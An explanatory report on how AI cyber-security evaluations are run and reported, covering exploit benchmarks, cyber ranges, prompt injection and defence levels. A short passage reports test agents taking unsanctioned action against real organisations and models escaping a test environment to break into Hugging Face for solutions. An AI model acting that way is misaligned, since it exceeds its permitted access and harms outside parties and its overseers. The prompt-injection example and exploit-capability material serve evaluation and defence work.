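# Reporting AI security evaluations across levels of defence

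## What a security evaluation of an AI system measures

A security evaluation of an AI system is a controlled test of an attack. In some evaluations, the system is the attacker. Researchers give a language model tools and a target, such as a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. In others, researchers attack the system and record how often they can make it do something its operator forbids. Governments, AI companies and academic groups run these tests, and they mostly publish the share of attempts that succeeded.

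An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the target was protected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has tested models on simulated corporate networks with different levels of defence. In April 2026, Anthropic's model took over a network that nobody was defending in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In December, two OpenAI models took over a different network in every completed run, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. That network had strict access controls and automated protection on its machines, but no staff or AI agents to respond to alarms. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that even the December result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according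 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### The AI as attacker and the AI as target

When the AI is the attacker, the evaluation measures what it can do. The tester usually runs the model as an agent, with software around it that lets it issue commands, read the output and choose its next step, for hours if necessary. The smallest common test is a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a format from hacking contests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes a player connecting to a server that has a flaw and a secret string, the flag, stored somewhere on it. For example, the server might run a web shop whose search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. A player who types a database command instead of a product name can read tables that customers should never see, find the flag in one of them and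 submit it. A script marks the attempt by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag.

The crafted search text in this example is an exploit, an input or program that uses a flaw to get something the attacker wants. Exploiting a flaw takes more than finding it. If a program crashes on an overlong file name, it has a flaw, but the attacker gains nothing until someone writes a file name that makes the program run the attacker's commands instead of crashing. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this step. It gives an agent an input that triggers a known flaw, in 898 cases drawn from real software, and measures how often the agent manages to run code it isn't authorised to run.

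A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks and defence. A single exploit gives access to only one part of the network. For example, an AI agent might take over a public web server, find an employee's password in a file there, use it to log in to an internal machine, and only from there reach the database it has to copy.

When the AI system is the target, a security evaluation measures how often someone can manipulate it. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection comes from a third party, who hides instructions in material the AI will read while working. For example, an assistant summarising a mailbox reads a message containing "forward the last invoice to this address" and forwards it, although the user didn't ask for this and may never notice.

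Both kinds of evaluation report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, in which the attacker reaches a defined goal. The goal matters as much as the conditions. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews tests with rates from about 24% to 98%. The lower figure is the share of 1,054 cases in which hidden instructions compromised an agent built on GPT-4. The 98% is how often an attack got its text into an agent's memory, and the same attack had an activation rate of 60%.

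The attempt budget is the number of tries, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), hours or dollars that the attacker may spend. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.3, the rate in AISI's April test, five tries give an 83% chance of success. That rate comes from only ten runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7% to 65%. Real tries are seldom independent, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. When Wang and colleagues raised their limit from two hours to six for two models, Claude Opus 4.6 found roughly 15 exploits in the first half hour and almost none after that. Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model, was still finding more well after two hours, so its two-hour score partly reflected the time limit.

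Finally, a threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they have at the outset and what they want. A simple example is an outsider with no passwords who knows the address of a company's website and wants its customer records. Changing the threat model can change the result substantially. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attack 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws. It succeeded on 16.1% of the tasks when given only each application's location, and on 33.0% when given more concrete hints about the same applications.

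### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

AI companies safeguard the models they release by training them to refuse certain requests, adding classifiers (separate filters that detect and stop dangerous use), and limiting what the models can access. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do as an attacker often ask for some of these safeguards to be turned off. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a cyber test of July 2026, calls this common practice in frontier evaluations, done to assess the models' maximum capability. OpenAI (2026) likewise describes testing its models without the classifiers that guard its public products.

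A model that scores zero with its filters on may be unable to carry out the attack, or the filters may have stopped it, and the score does not show which. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system does not significantly raise cyber risk. It bases this argument on inability, meaning that the system cannot do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards", a claim that only a test without safeguards can support.

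Evaluations run with safeguards "off" rarely remove all of them, though. The access programmes that Wang and colleagues used removed the filters that act while a model is running, but not the refusals it had learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 times. Even without filters, a test may not find the most a model can do. AISI called its December result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. According to Help Net Security, better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could each have improved the score. The same score can therefore understate what a model is capable of and overstate what it would achieve against a company with a competent security team.

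The practice can also cause harm. In the July test, AISI turned off the developers' classifiers and left internet access on, and in 10 of 122 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In OpenAI's case, models working on ExploitGym escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to get the solutions.

### Model safeguards and target defences

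Switching off a model's safeguards does not change the target's defences. An undefended target has known weaknesses and nothing that blocks, detects or responds to an attack. Hardening a target means removing its weaknesses or making them harder to exploit, for example through patching, access limits and memory protections. An evaluator can test a model with its safeguards on or off against an undefended or a hardened target, and each combination measures something different.

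| | Undefended target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards off** | Can the model carry out this attack at all, when nothing stands in its way? | How much of that ability survives ordinary protective measures? |
| **Safeguards on** | Can someone with the released model get it to attack an easy target? | Can someone with the released model get it to attack a well-protected target? |

The ExploitGym results for GPT-5.5 fill three of these cells. With both OpenAI's filters and the target software's standard protections off, the model produced 120 working exploits from the 898 cases. Wang and colleagues then reran the successful cases with the protections on, and 21 exploits still worked. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, these blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the model made any tool calls.

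The filters would have produced that last zero against any target, however weak, so the lower right cell tells us nothing about the software under attack until somebody finds a way past them. The zero is also rather weak evidence about the filters, because the researchers used their default prompt, which did not try to disguise the request. A determined attacker presumably would.

The two kinds of evaluation overlap in the bottom row, because to fill it properly a tester has to attack the model's safeguards, which makes the AI system the target. OpenAI published such a figure for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The top row covers whether any help the models gave would have been enough to break into anything.

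AISI separates the barriers in much the same way in a passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An attacker outside the laboratory faces safeguards and monitoring on the model, and must then gain a first foothold in the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. A test of prompt injection, by contrast, has only one set of defences to vary, because the AI system is the target and its safeguards are the target's defences. Switching them off gives the undefended case.

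### From question sets to defended networks

The first cyber evaluations of language models were sets of graded questions, which Ghanem, who worked on AISI's tests, recalls as the usual form in 2023. These tests are cheap to run, but a model's knowledge of attacks turned out to be a poor guide to its ability to carry them out. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which models scored about 70% for knowledge and 20–40% on multi-step adversarial tasks.

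AISI went almost directly to capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. It commissioned its own first, because it thought it knew better than a contest organiser which risks it wanted to model, and later adapted public ones as well. Public contests come with a human baseline because hundreds of people have already tried the tasks. But many of those people also post their solutions online, so the solutions may be in a model's training data.

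In 2025 CTFs could still be difficult for a good model, but that soon changed. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that solve rates on contest-style tasks rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93% on Cybench, a widely used set of 40 challenges. No model had completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025; a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

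CTFs have problems besides saturation. Rodriguez and colleagues had already objected that a high score on, say, a reverse-engineering task does not help a defender decide what to buy or which procedure to change. Ghanem objected that CTFs bear little resemblance to a company's network. They run mostly on Linux servers, every machine can usually reach every other, and there are few false trails. They rarely involve the slow work of mapping an unfamiliar network, because contest players would find it boring, but an AI attacker may well get stuck at this stage. Above all, Ghanem had great difficulty finding CTFs with good defensive monitoring, though Ghanem would probably have wanted to check first whether a model can avoid being caught.

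Cyber ranges dealt with some of this. The Last Ones, the AISI network from April 2026, requires a chain of 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how nine milestones along the chain give credit for partial progress, which a single flag cannot do. But The Last Ones is one of two ranges that AISI describes as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. After the April runs, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It was also concerned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

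OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Success against an undefended network therefore cannot show that a model has reached this threshold.

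Several groups built harder targets during 2026. Liu and colleagues added honeypots (decoys that expose an intruder who touches them) and protective software to some of their ranges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests on real software and hardware, where the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones. AISI's December range, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in. All of these are harder to attack than a server with a known vulnerability, but for different reasons. A patched machine has fewer openings but doesn't change during the attack, while a defending agent can change the passwords partway through.

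## What counts as a level of defence

A defence level is a stated combination of hardening and active defence under which a tester obtained a result. Active defence means people or software that detect and respond to attacks in progress. Hardening and active defence each have several components, which interrupt an attack at different points.

In the earlier example, an AI agent uses a password from a company's web server to copy a database from an internal machine. If the company has patched the known flaw in the web server, the agent needs one that nobody has reported. If the company uses multi-factor authentication, the password is useless without the employee's phone. Antivirus software on the internal machine might block the agent's tools. A monitoring system might raise an alert when the web server logs in to a machine it doesn't normally contact. A security analyst, or an AI agent doing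 the analyst's job, then has to read the alert and disable the account before the copying finishes.

The components in this example are known flaws (present or removed), access and configuration controls, automated blocking, detection, and response. Removing flaws and limiting access are hardening, while detection and response are active defence. Automated blocking falls between the two, since antivirus software reacts to an attack but doesn't investigate it or work out what the intruder will try next. Detection is worth little without response, because an alert doesn't slow the attacker down unless someone acts on it.

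Each component also comes in degrees. Patching, for example, takes time, and the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, sets deadlines for it in its *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017). An organisation at the lowest level above zero has 48 hours to patch an online service if the vendor rates the flaw as critical or a working exploit exists, and two weeks otherwise. An organisation that complies can therefore still be open to a published exploit for two days. Patching also does nothing about flaws that nobody has reported, though memory protections and access limits can make those harder to exploit.

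### The same components in an AI agent

An AI agent that somebody is trying to manipulate has defences of roughly the same kinds.

| Component | Computer network | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Patches for reported flaws | Training against known jailbreaks and prompt injections |
| Access and configuration | Multi-factor authentication, restricted accounts | Limits on the tools, files and websites the agent can use |
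| Automated blocking | Antivirus software, network filters | Filters on the model's inputs and outputs |
| Detection | Logs and alerts | Monitoring of the agent's actions and reasoning |
| Response | Staff or AI agents who cut off the intruder | Stopping the task or suspending the account |

OpenAI uses most of these for GPT-6 Astra. Besides refusal training and classifiers, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox (the enclosed area it normally works in) and blocks the unsafe ones. Other monitors follow the model's reasoning and actions. When the model is used inside OpenAI, these monitors page staff who can stop the work. When a monitor pauses a customer's task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the customer to review the action, but a task sent through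 the API stops.

The comparison with networks is weakest for known flaws. A good patch permanently removes a flaw from a program, but training a model only makes a bad response less likely, and the same attack in different words may still work.

A component's value also depends on the system around it. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured how often they caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. Adding a written policy on when the model must ask the user for approval cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, because there was much less left to prevent. A tester therefore can't give each component a fixed score and add up the scores.

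### Difficulty and realism

Task difficulty is how much skill and effort a task takes, and defence is only one thing that affects it. A model may fail to solve a cipher on a server with no protection. Hints make a task easier without changing the defences. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more concrete hints about the same web applications, its success rate roughly doubled.

Predictions of difficulty can also be wrong. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities, groups the challenges in its FrontierCyber suite by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges but only 14% of the Easy ones. A reader who took "Hard" to mean "well defended" would conclude that better defences made no difference to Sol, but the test was not designed to show that.

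Realism is how closely a target resembles something people use. Many real organisations have unpatched machines that nobody monitors, so a target can be realistic and undefended. A tester can also take real software and switch off one of its protections. In Irregular's tests, Astra found a new flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser (the part that runs the code in web pages) and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary installation, Astra would also have needed a way out of the sandbox.

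A model may score 60% on one test and 10% on another because the second target is better defended, or because the task is harder for some other reason. To measure the effect of defence, a tester has to keep the task the same and change only the defensive components. Wang and colleagues did this by rerunning successful exploits with the software's standard protections turned on.

### Why some levels cannot be ranked

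We can write a defence level as a list of five entries, *d* = (*d*₁, …, *d*₅), one for each component. Level A is at least as strong as level B if it is at least as strong in every entry. If A has better patching and B has better response, this rule doesn't rank them, so the ordering is a partial order.

For example, one network might be patched but unmonitored, while another is unpatched but has a good security team. On either network, an attacker has to get in and then finish the attack before anybody removes them, so the chance of success is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of finishing once inside. The numbers below are invented.

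| Attacker | Patched, no monitoring | Unpatched, good security team |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunist with a published exploit | 2% × 100% = 2% | 90% × 20% = 18% |
| Skilled intruder with an unreported flaw | 60% × 100% = 60% | 95% × 40% = 38% |

The patched network is much safer against the opportunist, because the published exploit rarely works there. It is less safe than the other network against the skilled intruder, because patching doesn't remove an unreported flaw and nobody is there to notice the break-in. We could rank the two networks by assuming a mix of attackers. With these numbers, the patched network has the lower average success rate as long as fewer than about 42% of attackers are skilled. But we would then have to justify the mix, because the ranking depends on it.

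An attacker can be described without naming a particular gang or government. ASD advises organisations to consider which techniques they want to stop and how determined the targeting is, rather than who is behind it, because a capable group may use advanced methods on one victim and basic ones on another.

There is some evidence that AI attackers improve unevenly against different components. Irregular also tests models on short tasks in separate skills. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evasion rose from 51% to 52%. If these tasks are representative, the newer model was a bigger problem for a company that relied on hardening than for one that relied on detecting intruders.

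Even ranking levels entry by entry depends on the assumption that extra protection never makes a system less secure. This is usually right, but security products are software and have their own flaws. ASD's patching rules cover these products alongside web browsers and email programs.

### What existing scales measure

Security agencies and standards bodies have graded defences for years, though not for the purpose of comparing AI evaluations. The Essential Eight covers eight measures, including patching, multi-factor authentication, limits on administrator accounts and regular backups. ASD grades organisations from Maturity Level Zero to Maturity Level Three, and above zero it ties each level to a kind of attacker:

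- Level One is meant for attackers who use widely available tools on any victim they can find.
- Level Two is meant for attackers who put more time into a target, for example by phishing for passwords or getting around weak multi-factor authentication.
- Level Three is meant for attackers who rely less on public tools, steal the tokens that prove a user has logged in, and cover their tracks.

ASD warns that even Level Three will not stop an attacker who is willing and able to spend enough time, money and effort.

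Evaluators could borrow the specific requirements, such as the patching deadlines, because these would let another team build a similar target. The eight measures offer less to borrow for active defence because ASD describes them as a minimum set of preventative measures, although the revision that ASD (2023) announced also addressed incident detection and response on internet-facing systems. Backups reduce the damage if an attacker deletes data, but they don't stop anyone from breaking in or stealing it. They can therefore lower the harm from an attack without changing the attack success rate.

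A level's requirements can also change while its name stays the same. In 2023, 25% of Australian federal entities reached Level Two overall. The share then fell to 15% and recovered to 22% in 2025, as IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* reported. ASD says the share has been lower since 2023 because it tightened the Level Two requirements that November. Chris Horlyck of ASD confirmed that organisations had seemed to go backwards although their security had not got worse, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. In June ASD (2026) began consulting on a replacement for the Essential Eight. An AI evaluation against "a Level Two network" would need to state which version of the requirements it used, or a later result against "Level Two" might not be comparable.

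The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, divides organisations into three implementation groups according to their risks and resources. Its *Guide to Implementation Groups (IG)* (2024) lists size, types of data and types of threat among the factors. The first group has 56 measures to put in place, the second adds 74 and the third another 23, for a total of 153. CIS uses the groups to recommend what an organisation should do, but does not measure how hard the organisation is to break into afterwards.

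Two features of the CIS groups would still be useful to an evaluator. First, each group includes all the measures of the one before, so anyone can rank two groups without naming an attacker. Second, CIS describes the staff. An organisation in the second group employs people responsible for protecting its systems, and one in the third commonly has specialists, such as penetration testers. Evaluators will mostly describe a target's machines, but whether anyone is on duty may matter just as much.

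Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, grades a target by the effort needed to break it. Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators look for flaws and estimate the "attack potential" that someone would need to exploit each one. This estimate has five factors:

- time, from less than a day to more than six months
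- expertise, from a layman to experts in several different fields
- knowledge of the target, from public information to secrets that only a few people know
- access to the target, which the standard calls the window of opportunity
- equipment.

The evaluators then compare the result with the attack potential that the product is supposed to resist, which may be Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. A product can pass with known flaws if exploiting them requires a higher potential. Even at the top grade, a product may have flaws that require a potential "beyond high" to exploit.

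This comes closest to what an AI evaluation needs, because it covers the whole target, not just a checklist of measures. It also needs a lot of judgement. Common Criteria gives example values for the factors but warns that they are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for each technology. For example, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a separate guide for smartcards, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025).

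AI makes the estimates less stable. The methodology already allows one factor to substitute for another, so an expert may need less time than a layman. A capable model can supply expertise to an attacker who has none, and many agents working in parallel can shorten the time. A layman may therefore be able to break a product this year that only an expert could break last year, even though the product hasn't changed. An evaluator who uses these factors has to state which model the attacker has and how much computing it may use.

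The last of these scales applies to AI companies themselves. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Each level corresponds to a category of attacker. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, SL1 holds off amateurs, SL3 holds off criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a company that is a nation state's priority target.

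A more detailed grid underlies these levels. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. RAND based the scores on a rough average of expert opinion, and describes its attacker categories as thresholds on a continuum. A grid like this suits a partial order well because it can show that a company is strong against remote break-ins but weak against bribed employees. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later used five levels of attacker again, with 44 kinds of attack on research secrets.

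RAND's levels describe defence against theft, so they can't be applied directly to an attacker who wants to shut down a hospital's computers. They have also needed more detail. RAND suggested preliminary measures for each level in 2024, and in 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first revision of the requirements for the top level.

### An illustrative scale

Here is one way to turn the components into four levels. It is only an illustration, and no standards body uses it.

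| Level | Network as target | AI agent as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Undefended | Known flaws present; nothing blocks, detects or responds | Safeguards off and broad permissions |
| 1. Hardened | Known flaws patched; access limits and memory protections on | Training against manipulation and narrow permissions |
| 2. Automatically protected | Level 1, plus blocking software and alerts that nobody answers | Level 1, plus input and output filters and logs that nobody reads |
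| 3. Actively defended | Level 2, plus people or AI agents who respond | Level 2, plus monitors that can stop the agent |

Each level includes the one before, as in the CIS groups, so a reader can rank any two of them. AISI's April network, The Last Ones, would be at level 0. Its December network, Zero Energy, would be at level 2 because it had strict access controls and automated protection but no defenders.

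Many real targets don't fit this scale, including the unpatched network with a good security team and Irregular's up-to-date browser with its sandbox off. Level 3 would include both a bank with a large security department and a small firm where one person looks at the alerts on weekdays. The scale is therefore useful for sorting results roughly, but nobody could rebuild a target from its level number alone.

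### What "hardened" meant for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI and Irregular made statements about GPT-6 Astra that seem to contradict each other. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability, which requires success against hardened systems. Irregular, which tested the model, wrote that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

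On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had rated any model Critical. Neither announcement listed the protections that make a target hardened. The closest OpenAI came was to say that Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems".

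Part of the evidence came from long tests in OpenAI's lab. Its experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating-system kernel, the core that controls the rest of the system. They gave it the source code, working builds and common research tools, and let it use the web and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but did not give Astra any ideas.

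After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and could run commands on the computer when an HTML file was opened. The experts then realised that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the stable release. This took another 12 hours, according to OpenAI. The success against the stable release is the stronger evidence, since people use that version. But the 12-hour figure understates the time needed to break it from scratch, because Astra already had an attack on a very similar version.

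In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system in a "hardened configuration". An outsider would first need some other way onto the machine. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws in this attack, but two days later it wrote that Astra had used one.

OpenAI and Irregular can both be right. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", which may mean something stricter than a browser with its normal protections. Irregular also tested under different conditions, in environments without public internet access. Finally, a single success shows that Astra can break a particular target, but a failure within the limits of a test doesn't prove that it can't break another.

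We can infer less from Astra's failures on fully hardened targets if there were few such targets. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges in FrontierCyber. Irregular doesn't state whether these were the fully hardened targets, but suppose they were, and that Astra had the same independent chance *p* of solving each. Its chance of failing all seven would be (1 − *p*)^7, which is still 5% when *p* is about 35%. Seven failures are therefore compatible with a fairly high success rate.

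OpenAI's case also has a gap, because one route to the Critical threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, and a browser and a kernel are only two. OpenAI also relied on benchmarks, including ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI calls the target in that benchmark a "hardened, production-like JavaScript engine", but adds that it isn't a full browser. In the system card, OpenAI therefore uses "hardened" for one part of a browser as well as for a whole operating system. OpenAI doesn't describe a security team trying to stop Astra in any of these tests, so the results are weak evidence of what Astra could do against a company that has one.

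The label "hardened" needs a list of components to go with it. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the product names and detailed configurations, since some systems may still be unpatched. But it could probably have stated which kinds of protection were on, and whether anyone was monitoring the systems, without naming the browser. If Irregular had given the same information for its fully hardened targets, readers could tell whether those targets had any protection that Astra had not already beaten in OpenAI's lab.

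## Software exploits with protections switched off and on

ExploitGym provides the cleanest evidence of hardening's effect, because Wang and colleagues tested the same flaws with the targets' protections off and then on. They published the first results in May 2026.

Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 520 use flaws in ordinary programs such as the video converter FFmpeg. Another 185 use flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge, and 193 use flaws in the Linux kernel. Developers have since patched all the flaws. The agent gets the source code, a compiled copy of the program, a description of the flaw and the input that triggers it, but not the patch. To succeed, it has to run code on a separate target and bring back a secret string that it has no permission to read. An AI judge then checks that the agent used the assigned flaw and not an easier one nearby.

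A tester can switch these protections on or off:

- Address randomisation puts a program's code and data in a different place in memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't know the addresses in advance.
- A stack canary is a secret value stored beside a function's return address, so that an attacker who overwrites the address usually changes the canary too and the program shuts down.
- The V8 heap sandbox confines JavaScript objects to one region of memory, so that corrupting an object doesn't open up the rest of the process.
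- A limit on user namespaces, a Linux feature, keeps ordinary programs away from parts of the kernel that they could otherwise reach.

Address randomisation applies to all three groups of targets, and each of the other three protections applies to one group. All four are forms of hardening, but the target still contains a known, unpatched flaw even with everything on. It would therefore fall between levels 0 and 1 on the illustrative scale.

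### Results with protections off and on

With the protections off and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and none of the other four models solved more than 15.

The retention ratio is the share of tasks solved with protections off that are still solved when rerun with protections on. Each cell below gives the number solved with protections off, the number still solved with them on, and the retention ratio in brackets. The ratios and totals are calculated from the paper's counts.

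| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 (23%) | 38 → 17 (45%) | 12 → 3 (25%) | 157 → 45 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 (14%) | 27 → 3 (11%) | 22 → 8 (36%) | 120 → 21 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 (5%) | 15 → 0 (0%) | 1 → 1 (100%) | 54 → 3 (6%) |
| Four other models | 30 → 0 (0%) | 7 → 0 (0%) | 1 → 0 (0%) | 38 → 0 (0%) |

The protections stopped most of the exploits, but they cut the weaker models' scores by a much larger proportion. Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with protections off, and 15 times as many with them on. On V8, Mythos Preview scored 38 and GPT-5.5 scored 27 with protections off, compared with 17 and 3 with them on. The undefended scores alone would have made these models look much closer than they were.

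A retention ratio therefore depends on the attacker as well as the protections. In May, standard protections stopped about 94% of GPT-5.4's exploits and 71% of Mythos Preview's, so an analyst who had measured only GPT-5.4 could have overestimated how well the protections stop AI-written exploits in general.

The comparison between models isn't perfectly fair, because each model's ratio covers a different set of tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved only 91 of the same tasks, and it would be better to compare them on those. Some counts are also very small. Mythos Preview's 3 out of 12 on the kernel is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 57%, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.5 is better at getting past kernel protections.

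Wang and colleagues describe in detail one of the successes that GPT-5.4 lost when the defences were switched back on. The model started from a V8 flaw that looked almost harmless, because the input known to trigger it crashed only the debug version and caused an ordinary error in the release version. GPT-5.4 still turned it into a working exploit, which was impressive, but the exploit relied on predictable addresses and on access to memory that the sandboxes would have closed off. With the defences on, as they are in a normally configured browser, the model could no longer run its code.

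### What the reruns leave out

Wang and colleagues reran tasks with protections on only if the model had already solved them with protections off. Mythos Preview failed 741 of the 898 tasks with protections off, so it never tried those with protections on. It would therefore be wrong to report its success rate with protections on as 45 out of 898, or 5%.

A single failure to exploit a flaw without protections doesn't show that a model would also fail with them, so it doesn't justify this shortcut. Success is partly luck, and each model had only one attempt per task in the main runs.

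Suppose a model has a chance *p*ᵢ of solving task *i* with protections off and *q*ᵢ with them on, and that separate runs are independent. In a large set of tasks, the retention ratio will be close to

Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ,

while the ratio of the two success rates is

Σ *q*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ.

The retention ratio can't be the larger of the two, because *p*ᵢ is never above 1. For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, with or without the protections. It solves about 50 tasks at first and about 25 of those on the rerun, so the retention ratio is about 50% even though the protections had no effect.

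To measure how much of the drop is luck, evaluators can have the model repeat its solved tasks with the protections still off. Without that control, we can only guess. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a separate test on V8, gave each model three tries at each flaw. On the median flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, it succeeded in two of the three tries. If its ExploitGym exploits were about as repeatable, a rerun with nothing changed would have reproduced around 105 of the 157. The protections would then account only for the fall from 105 to 45, which means they would have stopped about 57% of exploits, not 71%. This is a rough estimate because the tasks and time limits differed, but luck seems unlikely to explain most of the drop.

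The judge introduces another bias by excluding successes that used a flaw other than the assigned one. With protections off, Mythos Preview captured the secret string on 226 tasks, but it used a different flaw on 69 of them. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times. Excluding these cases makes sense for measuring how dangerous a particular flaw is, but a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. If an agent got around a protection by switching to another flaw, the benchmark would count a successful attack as a failure.

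The retention ratio has one clear advantage over the ordinary success rate: flaws that are impossible to exploit can't affect it, because it only counts flaws that a model has already exploited. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many, because the benchmark doesn't include a reference solution for every task. Any such flaws lower the success rate of every model.

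A better version of the test would rerun each model with protections on for more than just the tasks it had already solved. Between them, the models solved 239 tasks across all the experiments, including some six-hour runs. Mythos Preview failed to solve 82 of these in its two-hour run, although they were clearly exploitable, and these would have been the most informative tasks to add.

The published results only compare runs with no protections to runs with the standard set. The switches are independent, so a tester could turn on address randomisation alone, then the heap sandbox alone, then both. Until someone does this, the totals don't show which protection stopped a given exploit.

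### ExploitBench and the V8 sandbox

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench tests how far models get in exploiting 41 flaws in V8 with the protections on throughout. It uses default release builds with address randomisation, stack canaries and the heap sandbox. Its 16 flags mark steps from running the faulty code to running the attacker's own. Automated checks award the flags, without an AI judge.

The flags fall into five tiers. The table shows the number of flaws on which a model earned at least one flag in a tier, except in the last row, which counts only full code execution.

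| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some access to memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the stronger models gained some control inside the sandbox but rarely or never got out. GPT-5.5 had some control inside it on 13 flaws but got outside on only 2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got outside on none of 16. If only success or failure had been recorded, these models would have looked no better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which never gained any control inside the sandbox.

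Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 21 of 35 flaws, or 60%. Lee and Brumley put its chance of making this step at close to 1, but their figure covers only the 21 flaws on which it succeeded, so it was bound to be high. The 60% is more useful, but it isn't a retention ratio, because nobody tested the same flaws with the sandbox off, and some kinds of control inside the sandbox may be too weak to allow an escape.

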